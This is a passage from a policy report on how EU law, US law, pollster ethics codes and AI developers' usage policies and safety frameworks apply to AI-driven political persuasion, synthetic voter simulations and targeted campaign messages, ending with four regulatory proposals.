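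Researchers at the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory studied Cyprus's election in May by searching the platforms' advertising libraries for the names of parties and 753 candidates. Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, reports what they found:

| Platform | Political advertisements found | Removals |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least 2,457 | Under 1% while running, then 687 notices within 30 hours of a meeting with the researchers |
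| TikTok | 887 | One in the first 220 days, then 631 within five days of a meeting |
| Google | 15 | Not reported |

TikTok had banned political advertising long before the regulation. The sudden removals suggest that Meta and TikTok could recognise many of these advertisements once somebody pointed them out. Meta asked buyers whether an advertisement was political but didn't check whether the buyers were candidates. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Google verifies advertisers' identities, which may explain its much lower count. But Liberties found that Google removes prohibited advertisements from its public archive, so outside researchers may have missed some.

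The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of democracy-support organisations, had warned that campaigning would move to influencers, bots and other channels that are harder to monitor. The Hungarian evidence supports this. Liberties also concludes that the bans did not reduce online attempts to influence voters, but its report has no comparable total from before the bans. Neither investigation measured whether the advertisements changed votes.

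Hungary also had no working authority to enforce the regulation during the official campaign, so sponsors who hid the political nature of their advertisements faced little risk of penalties under it.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The advertising regulation protects voters mainly by controlling data and requiring disclosure, while Article 5 of the AI Act bans some AI systems because of how they influence people. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Another, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only to systems that have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour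 in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

The harm requirement makes these bans much narrower than the philosophical definitions of manipulation by Susser and colleagues and by Tarsney. A chatbot that deceives people in debt into taking ruinous loans causes obvious financial loss, but the harm is harder to identify when a deceptive advertisement changes a vote. If an AI system sent older people a false election date, some could lose their chance to vote, but it is unclear whether a regulator would consider that significant harm. Under the Act's recital 29, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation, so tailoring an honest argument to its reader is very unlikely to break the bans.

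Article 5 can cover a system that works poorly, because the aim of distorting behaviour is enough. But small effects make it harder to show that significant harm was likely. A model that only ranks harmful posts, as GPT-4 did in the *Nature* study, is also hard to bring under the ban, because it deceives nobody. A regulator could argue that ranking the posts and later spreading the top-ranked one form a single manipulative system, but the argument is weaker if a person spreads the post by hand.

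The 2026 amendments left this part of the law largely unchanged. They added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

### Systems meant to influence votes

The AI Act also lists *high-risk* uses, which are lawful if the system's provider meets duties such as assessing its risks, documenting how it works and making human oversight possible. Point 8(b) of Annex III covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people are not "directly exposed" to, such as tools for organising a campaign. Recital 62 gives the reason for listing these systems as the risk of "undue external interference with the right to vote".

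These duties do not apply yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendments moved the duties' starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties will therefore not apply during the French presidential election in spring 2027.

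The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of where the boundary lies:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Software that optimises who sees a political advertisement | Software that schedules rallies or selects topics to focus on |
| A party's chatbot that argues for its candidate | Software that drafts slogans for the party to review and deliver |
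| An app that matches users' views to parties | Academic models of how people vote |

A chatbot that argues with voters, like those in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, would be high-risk if a party used it in a campaign. Using the same model to write a leaflet would not make it high-risk if party staff checked the leaflet and sent it out. The *Science* study gives this distinction some support, because conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. A system that wrote a different message to each voter and sent it without review would probably be high-risk, because voters would receive its output directly.

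Software that checks the tone of campaign texts written by people can be exempt even if it falls within point 8(b), because it only improves finished human work. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

The examples come from draft guidance that the Commission was due to finalise by the end of 2026. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) supports the examples but calls for a clearer rule for general-purpose chatbots. Under the draft, a chatbot without safeguards against giving voting advice could count as high-risk even if its maker didn't design it for elections.

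### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess for their most powerful models, alongside cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines it as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signatories must test for this risk, decide whether it is acceptable and add safeguards if it isn't.

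This part of EU law comes closest to treating persuasive ability itself as a danger. It applies whether or not a campaign holds personal data or voters see the model's output directly. But it applies to the model's developer, not to the campaign, and the developer has considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The code's safety rules also apply only to models with *systemic risk*, which the AI Act presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Small models such as Jung and An's, which was trained on headline clicks, can predict reactions well with far less training computation. A firm that trained a similar model on political messages would probably have no duties under these rules.

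### Ten slogans and a list of postcodes

Suppose a party uses published census tables to create synthetic voters for every postcode. It tests ten slogans on them and uses the winning slogan in each area. The legal position changes as the campaign proceeds:

| Step | Data protection | Advertising regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating voters from census tables | Does not apply if nobody is identifiable | Record-keeping, if the party pays a supplier | Probably not high-risk |
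| Testing the slogans | Does not apply | The same | Probably not high-risk, as only staff see the results |
| Delivering leaflets to every home in a postcode | Does not apply | Labels, if the party pays a publisher | Not high-risk |
| Showing online advertisements to users by postcode | Applies | Consent and targeting notices | High-risk from December 2027 if AI optimises the targeting |

A census table contains counts of people, and a synthetic nurse aged 44 is not a real person, so neither is personal data. This would change if a table were detailed enough to identify someone, or if the party used digital twins of real voters, whose political opinions are sensitive data under the GDPR. Even if the party used such twins, the advertising regulation's targeting rules might not cover the test. They restrict using personal data to decide who receives an advertisement, and the party would be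 using the twins to decide what the advertisement says.

If the party pays a firm to choose the slogans, that firm probably provides a political advertising service, since the definition includes preparation. Ancillary services are exempt, but only if they have no direct influence on the content. The firm would have to record what service it provided, for whom and at what price, but not the rejected slogans or the predictions. Journalists, researchers and rival parties could ask for this information and learn that the party had paid for a simulation. If the party's own staff run the test, these duties don't apply, because in-house work falls only under the rules on online targeting.

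The regulation defines *targeting* as selecting recipients using personal data. A party that delivers leaflets to every home in a postcode doesn't need personal data, so it doesn't have to disclose that it gave different postcodes different slogans or that it used a simulation to choose them. If volunteers deliver the leaflets, the regulation's labelling rules don't apply either. A party that runs the simulation itself on public statistics and delivers its own leaflets can therefore probably stay outside all three laws, although national election rules may still apply.

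Online, a platform needs to know roughly where a user is, which is personal data. The party and the platform would need the user's explicit consent, and the notice would have to explain the targeting and any "additional analytical techniques", which could include the simulation. An advertisement shown to every visitor to a local newspaper's website would avoid these requirements, because it doesn't use personal data to choose who sees it.

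Postcodes can also be proxies for sensitive traits. If the party chooses a postcode because most residents share a religion, a regulator could argue that it is profiling them by religion. The party could reply that it classified a place, not the people who live there. The EDPB will have to settle this kind of dispute in its guidelines.

A supplier could lose the AI Act's exception by selling a single product that simulates reactions and then automatically shows each voter the winning slogan. In its examples for AI in courts, the European Commission judges connected functions together. If it applied the same reasoning to this product, the simulation would be part of a high-risk targeting system.

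None of these rules depends on the simulation's accuracy. Census tables don't record party affiliation or voting history, and Verasight's synthetic voters were least accurate for people without them, so the slogans may be badly chosen. But a party can make opposite promises to tenants and landlords even if the simulation is not very accurate. The EU's planned public repository of political advertisements would let anyone compare the two promises if they were made online, but it will not include paper leaflets.

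### The burden on small campaigns

Civil-society groups object that the definition of political advertising is broad enough to cover ordinary advocacy. A small charity that cannot assign a lawyer to each doubtful case, as a large party can, may decide not to advertise. Meta and Google have stopped carrying political ads in the EU, which hurts small groups more because they have fewer other ways to reach people. Law-abiding groups are also at a disadvantage to those that evade the bans.

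EU Commissioner Michael McGrath has correctly replied that the regulation does not ban political advertising. That doesn't help a charity that can no longer buy advertisements on the largest platforms. The regulation also exempts small firms from some duties and gives them more time for others, but most of these concessions help small sellers of advertising services rather than buyers such as the charity.

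The consent rules are probably a smaller burden than the loss of the platforms. A campaign needs no consent to show everyone the same advertisement, and small campaigns rarely have the money for a pre-test large enough to make targeting worthwhile. One proposal is for each country to publish a list of political topics before an election, so that groups know which advertisements count as political. Bressanelli and Bernardi point out that a government could use such a list against its critics.

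### The case for covering simulations

EPD argues that the draft guidance on the AI Act is too lenient towards systems that analyse voter data and predict behaviour. The Commission would exclude research that only informs people, but EPD says the same analysis is often used directly for microtargeting and should then count as a step towards influencing votes. It proposes testing whether the output is used in activities aimed at voters, whatever the analytical technique. EPD has systems like Cambridge Analytica's in mind, but this test would also cover the party with ten slogans.

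One reply is that the party could have done the same with an opinion poll and a map. A simulation that uses no personal data also doesn't invade anyone's privacy, and voters can judge the slogan for themselves. EPD's test could also be very broad, since almost everything a campaign does eventually contributes to a message to voters. Under it, a small party that used AI to compare two headlines might need to check whether its supplier had met the duties for a high-risk system.

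The reply is less convincing when messages differ between areas, because voters can judge only the version they receive. Lawmakers could address this without regulating simulations by requiring parties to publish every version of a message, whether printed or online, and the areas where it was used. That would expose contradictory promises whether a language model, a pollster or a local organiser had suggested them, and parties could still test slogans in private.

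## Disclosure standards, company policies and law in the United States

The United States has no general law on political targeting like the EU's. A US campaign that tests messages on synthetic respondents is subject mainly to the standards of professional associations, the terms of the company whose model it uses, and laws written for other purposes.

### When a simulation may be called a poll

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, amended its ethics code in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) counts only humans as participants or respondents. Researchers who include AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion must identify them, and should not call data created with AI a "poll" or a "survey". They must also explain how they generated the responses and checked the AI's output, though they may answer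 that this is unknown. Researchers working privately have to give this information to their client but not to the public, so the public may never learn of a campaign's message test.

The rules on AI came from a task force. In its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) rate synthetic responses as the riskiest of the core uses of AI that they considered. They see less risk in using synthetic responses to find faults in a questionnaire before people answer it. They also suspect that simulations are least accurate for the people who are most expensive to reach, whom pollsters would save the most money by simulating. Several task force members work for organisations that survey real people, including Gallup and Pew, but others work for Microsoft and Meta.

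The task force's sample wording for a synthetic study includes the sentence "A margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses." The usual margin-of-error formula would ignore the model's bias. The task force also advises against counting AI "instances", but its sample statement opens with a count of 500 synthetic responses, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a sample size.

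Market researchers have a similar code from the International Chamber of Commerce and Esomar, a global research association. ICC/Esomar (2025) require researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas, and how far humans oversaw the work. When researchers publish findings, they must disclose synthetic data that played "a significant role", which leaves them some discretion. They also need separate consent before anyone uses participants' data to try to change those participants' opinions, so a pollster cannot give respondents' answers to a campaign that wants to target them without that consent. The Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance from an American trade body, adds that building synthetic respondents from people's answers may itself go beyond what those people agreed to, most clearly when the synthetic respondents are digital twins.

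These codes bind members of the associations, and an AI company doesn't have to join one. Other organisations can still put pressure on the company by ignoring its results. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne doesn't collect synthetic polls, and gives its reasons in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). Excluding them also protects later research, because testers who compare a simulation with a polling average would otherwise partly be comparing it with other simulations.

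Pew goes further and refuses to model synthetic public opinion at all. It does use AI to sort open-ended answers into categories, and Deane promises to describe any meaningful use of this kind in a report's methodology. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, takes a more conditional position. It calls human data essential in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, but its researchers also study how to improve simulations. Huang reports in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans* that fine-tuning made models' answers more similar to people's. NORC runs its own survey panel, so it too has a stake in human data.

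### Four things a reader needs to see

To judge a synthetic result, a reader needs to know which model produced it, what data the personas came from, how it compared with real people's answers, and how large the errors were for each group. The existing standards cover these unevenly:

| | AAPOR's code | Task force's fuller list | ICC/Esomar's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How the responses were generated | Name, version, settings and dates | Method, in general terms |
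| Persona data | No separate item | Prompts, and any data used for fine-tuning | Sources of data |
| Human benchmark | Whether and how researchers validated the output | The same | Quality controls |
| Error by group | Not required | Known biases | Known or suspected biases |

The fuller list is voluntary, though the task force urges journals to require it. Researchers who use a vendor's tool may not be able to complete it, because vendors often withhold the model version and instructions. In that case, the task force wants them to state what they don't know.

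The last row shows the most serious gap. Verasight's digital twins estimated overall presidential approval closely but were far off for party groups. A vendor with similar results could describe its validation truthfully, report only the overall error and still comply with AAPOR's code. A useful disclosure would give the error for every group whose results the vendor reports, along with the number of real people in the comparison.

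The standards also deal mainly with opinions, but a message test has to be benchmarked against randomised experiments on people, not a poll. If a vendor recommends different messages for different groups, readers also need to see how well it predicted the differences in effect between those groups.

### What AI developers allow

OpenAI has the strictest rules on campaigning. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, as well as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use OpenAI's models to summarise polls, analyse data, and brainstorm slogans or draft speeches that a person will deliver, but not to run public chatbots or decide which audience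 should receive which message. The company says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt.

OpenAI's guidance doesn't mention synthetic voters, so whether a campaign may use them depends on what it does with them. Asking simulated voters which of ten slogans a candidate should use in a speech resembles the brainstorming that OpenAI permits. Using the same test to choose a slogan for each postcode means deciding which audience gets which message, which OpenAI prohibits. Testing finished advertisements to find the best one for everyone seems acceptable unless the campaign then has the model rewrite the advertisement in response to the results, because OpenAI also prohibits workflows that adapt messages for mass distribution.

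A political party in the EU can probably deliver different leaflets to different postcodes without breaking any of the three EU laws, but it would break OpenAI's rules if it used GPT-6 to choose the leaflets.

OpenAI separately bans profiling people without their authorisation and inferring sensitive attributes, so digital twins of real voters may break its rules. The campaigning rules have no equivalent for commercial advertisers, so a soft-drink company can test tailored messages but a candidate cannot.

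Anthropic has loosened its rules in stages. It once prohibited using its model, Claude, to promote any candidate, party or issue. In 2025 it replaced this with narrower bans on deception and on voter and campaign targeting. The blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns ended on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). A test on invented personas doesn't use any individual's profile, so it probably didn't violate the earlier ban either.

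The same revision combined the rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and applies them to both political and commercial deception. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of such accounts and sites. The rules would therefore still prohibit a system like the one GoLaxy described because of its false identities, even if its operators were allowed to tailor messages.

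Google's policy for its generative AI products, as revised in December 2024, prohibited deceptive claims about government and democratic processes but had no general ban on campaigning. Since 2020, Google has also barred election advertisers from targeting people by political affiliation and limited them mainly to age, gender and postcode. A campaign could therefore use a Google model to find a message for Republicans but could not have Google show the advertisement only to them.

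Outsiders have little evidence on how well these rules work. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week violated the company's election rules, or about five conversations, which is too few for a precise estimate. The analysis covered Claude's consumer app, but a company that simulates thousands of voters would normally connect its own software to the model. These policies also cannot stop a campaign from downloading an open-weight model, and such models predicted the effects of messages well too in the *Nature* study.

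### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Developers also have safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities to test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. The company would not release a model if its risk in any of these areas was still above "medium" after safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasive ability as medium.

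In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and chose to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk. The change matters because usage rules work only if the company notices violations, which isn't necessary for testing a model before release. OpenAI has nevertheless signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to assess its most powerful models for harmful manipulation.

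In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's 2024 framework set no threshold for persuasion because the company considered the ability too poorly understood.

DeepMind's threshold concerns changes that happen over the course of people's interactions with the model. It fits a chatbot that persuades voters in conversation much better than a model that ranks anti-vaccine posts written by somebody else, because the people who later read the top-ranked post never interact with the model. A developer could therefore test its chatbot's persuasiveness thoroughly without learning how useful the model would be to a propagandist who wants to pre-test messages.

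### What US law reaches

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech so strongly that a general ban on tailored campaign messages would almost certainly fail in court. Even a rule about data can count as a restriction on speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to tailor their sales pitches, partly because others could still use the same records. A law that barred campaigns but not shops from using consumer data would invite the same objection. A privacy law that applied to everyone would be easier to defend.

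The Supreme Court has been more willing to accept disclosure requirements. In *Citizens United* (2010), it freed companies to spend money on election advertising but upheld the requirement that sponsors identify themselves. Federal rules require paid campaign advertisements to name their sponsors, but don't require campaigns to disclose whom they targeted or how they chose the wording.

By the end of 2025, more than half of the states had laws on deepfakes in elections. These laws typically require a label on deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of candidates, or ban such material before a vote. They don't cover a truthful leaflet whose slogan was chosen because it performed best in a simulation. Some may not survive court challenges, since a federal judge struck down one of California's on free-speech grounds in August 2025.

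Older laws can apply when a targeted message intimidates voters. In 2020, two political operatives sent robocalls to Black neighbourhoods, falsely warning that police and debt collectors would use the records of people who voted by post. A federal court held them liable in 2023 under the Voting Rights Act and other laws. If they had first tested the script on synthetic voters, the test could have been evidence of their intent, though not an offence in itself.

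About twenty states also have general privacy laws. Most require a company to get consent before it uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The laws protect voters from campaigns only weakly, because most exempt non-profit organisations, exclude public records such as the voter file, and leave political opinions off the list of sensitive data. The laws do restrict the commercial data brokers that supply campaigns. Maryland, for example, bans the sale of sensitive data outright.

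### What voters accept

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants commissioned a survey of 1,568 likely voters about campaigns' use of AI. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, reports how many found each use unacceptable:

| Use by a campaign | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
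| AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure reduced opposition by only two to five points, which was not enough to make most people approve of the labeled content.

Julie Sweet of the association concluded that voters are more comfortable with AI doing "back-office" work, such as analysing data or drafting emails. Her conclusion is less convincing for drafting than for analysis, because 51% object to AI-written fundraising emails. Testing messages on synthetic voters is also back-office work, but voters who accept data analysis may not have considered that a campaign would use it to promise their neighbours something different.

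A 2020 survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation found that 72% of Americans wanted internet companies to give campaigns no information about users for targeting advertisements. Another 20% would have allowed broad details such as age, gender or postcode.

### Four proposals

A law requiring labels on published synthetic polls would extend AAPOR's rule to companies that ignore it. It would cover a candidate who publishes a favourable simulation as a poll to make their support appear to be growing, and it would place almost no burden on honest publishers. But it would miss most message tests, because they are private. The law should also require publishers to report the human benchmark and the errors by group, because readers can't tell a good simulation from a bad one by the word "synthetic" alone.

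A different remedy, for contradictory promises, is a public archive of every version of an advertisement and its intended audience. Washington State requires companies that sell online political advertising to disclose which demographic groups the ads targeted and reached. In 2022 a judge there fined Meta $24.7 million for hundreds of violations of the state's disclosure law, and Meta appealed. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from enforcing its own disclosure law against newspapers' websites, so a national archive would be legally safer if the law required campaigns to publish the records.

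An archive would miss rejected drafts, unpaid posts and word of mouth. It would also work badly for chatbots. A campaign chatbot used by 100,000 voters would produce 100,000 versions of the message, and publishing them would expose what those voters said in private. The archive could instead store the campaign's instructions to the chatbot. These would show whether the campaign gave opposite instructions for tenants and landlords, but not every promise in the chatbot's replies.

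Limits on targeting data would protect privacy and make it harder to single out people who are ill or in debt. They would probably do less to reduce persuasion. In Tappin and colleagues' experiment, targeting by one characteristic worked about as well as targeting by several. If that characteristic is party, which many states list in their voter files, a campaign could keep most of the gain from targeting without buying data from brokers. A campaign could also avoid the limits altogether by using census tables and ZIP codes.

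All these measures largely fail to address the danger that the *Nature* team demonstrated with anti-vaccine posts, because someone can rank posts by predicted harm in private and without data on real voters. Developers could test a model for this ability by taking posts whose effects researchers have already measured in experiments, showing the model pairs of them, and counting how often it picks the more harmful one. With 200 independent pairs, a model that guesses would score between about 43% and 57% in 95 of 100 such tests, so a score of 65% would be good evidence of real ability. The developer should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as picking the post with more likes, which a propagandist could use without AI.

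A high score would be a reason to watch for customers who rank large numbers of harmful messages and to keep records of what they asked. It wouldn't be a reason to withhold the model, because health agencies have legitimate uses for the same ability. The test would miss small models trained for the purpose and open-weight models that nobody monitors after they are downloaded. Outside researchers would also need the developer's permission to run it on some commercial models. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing".
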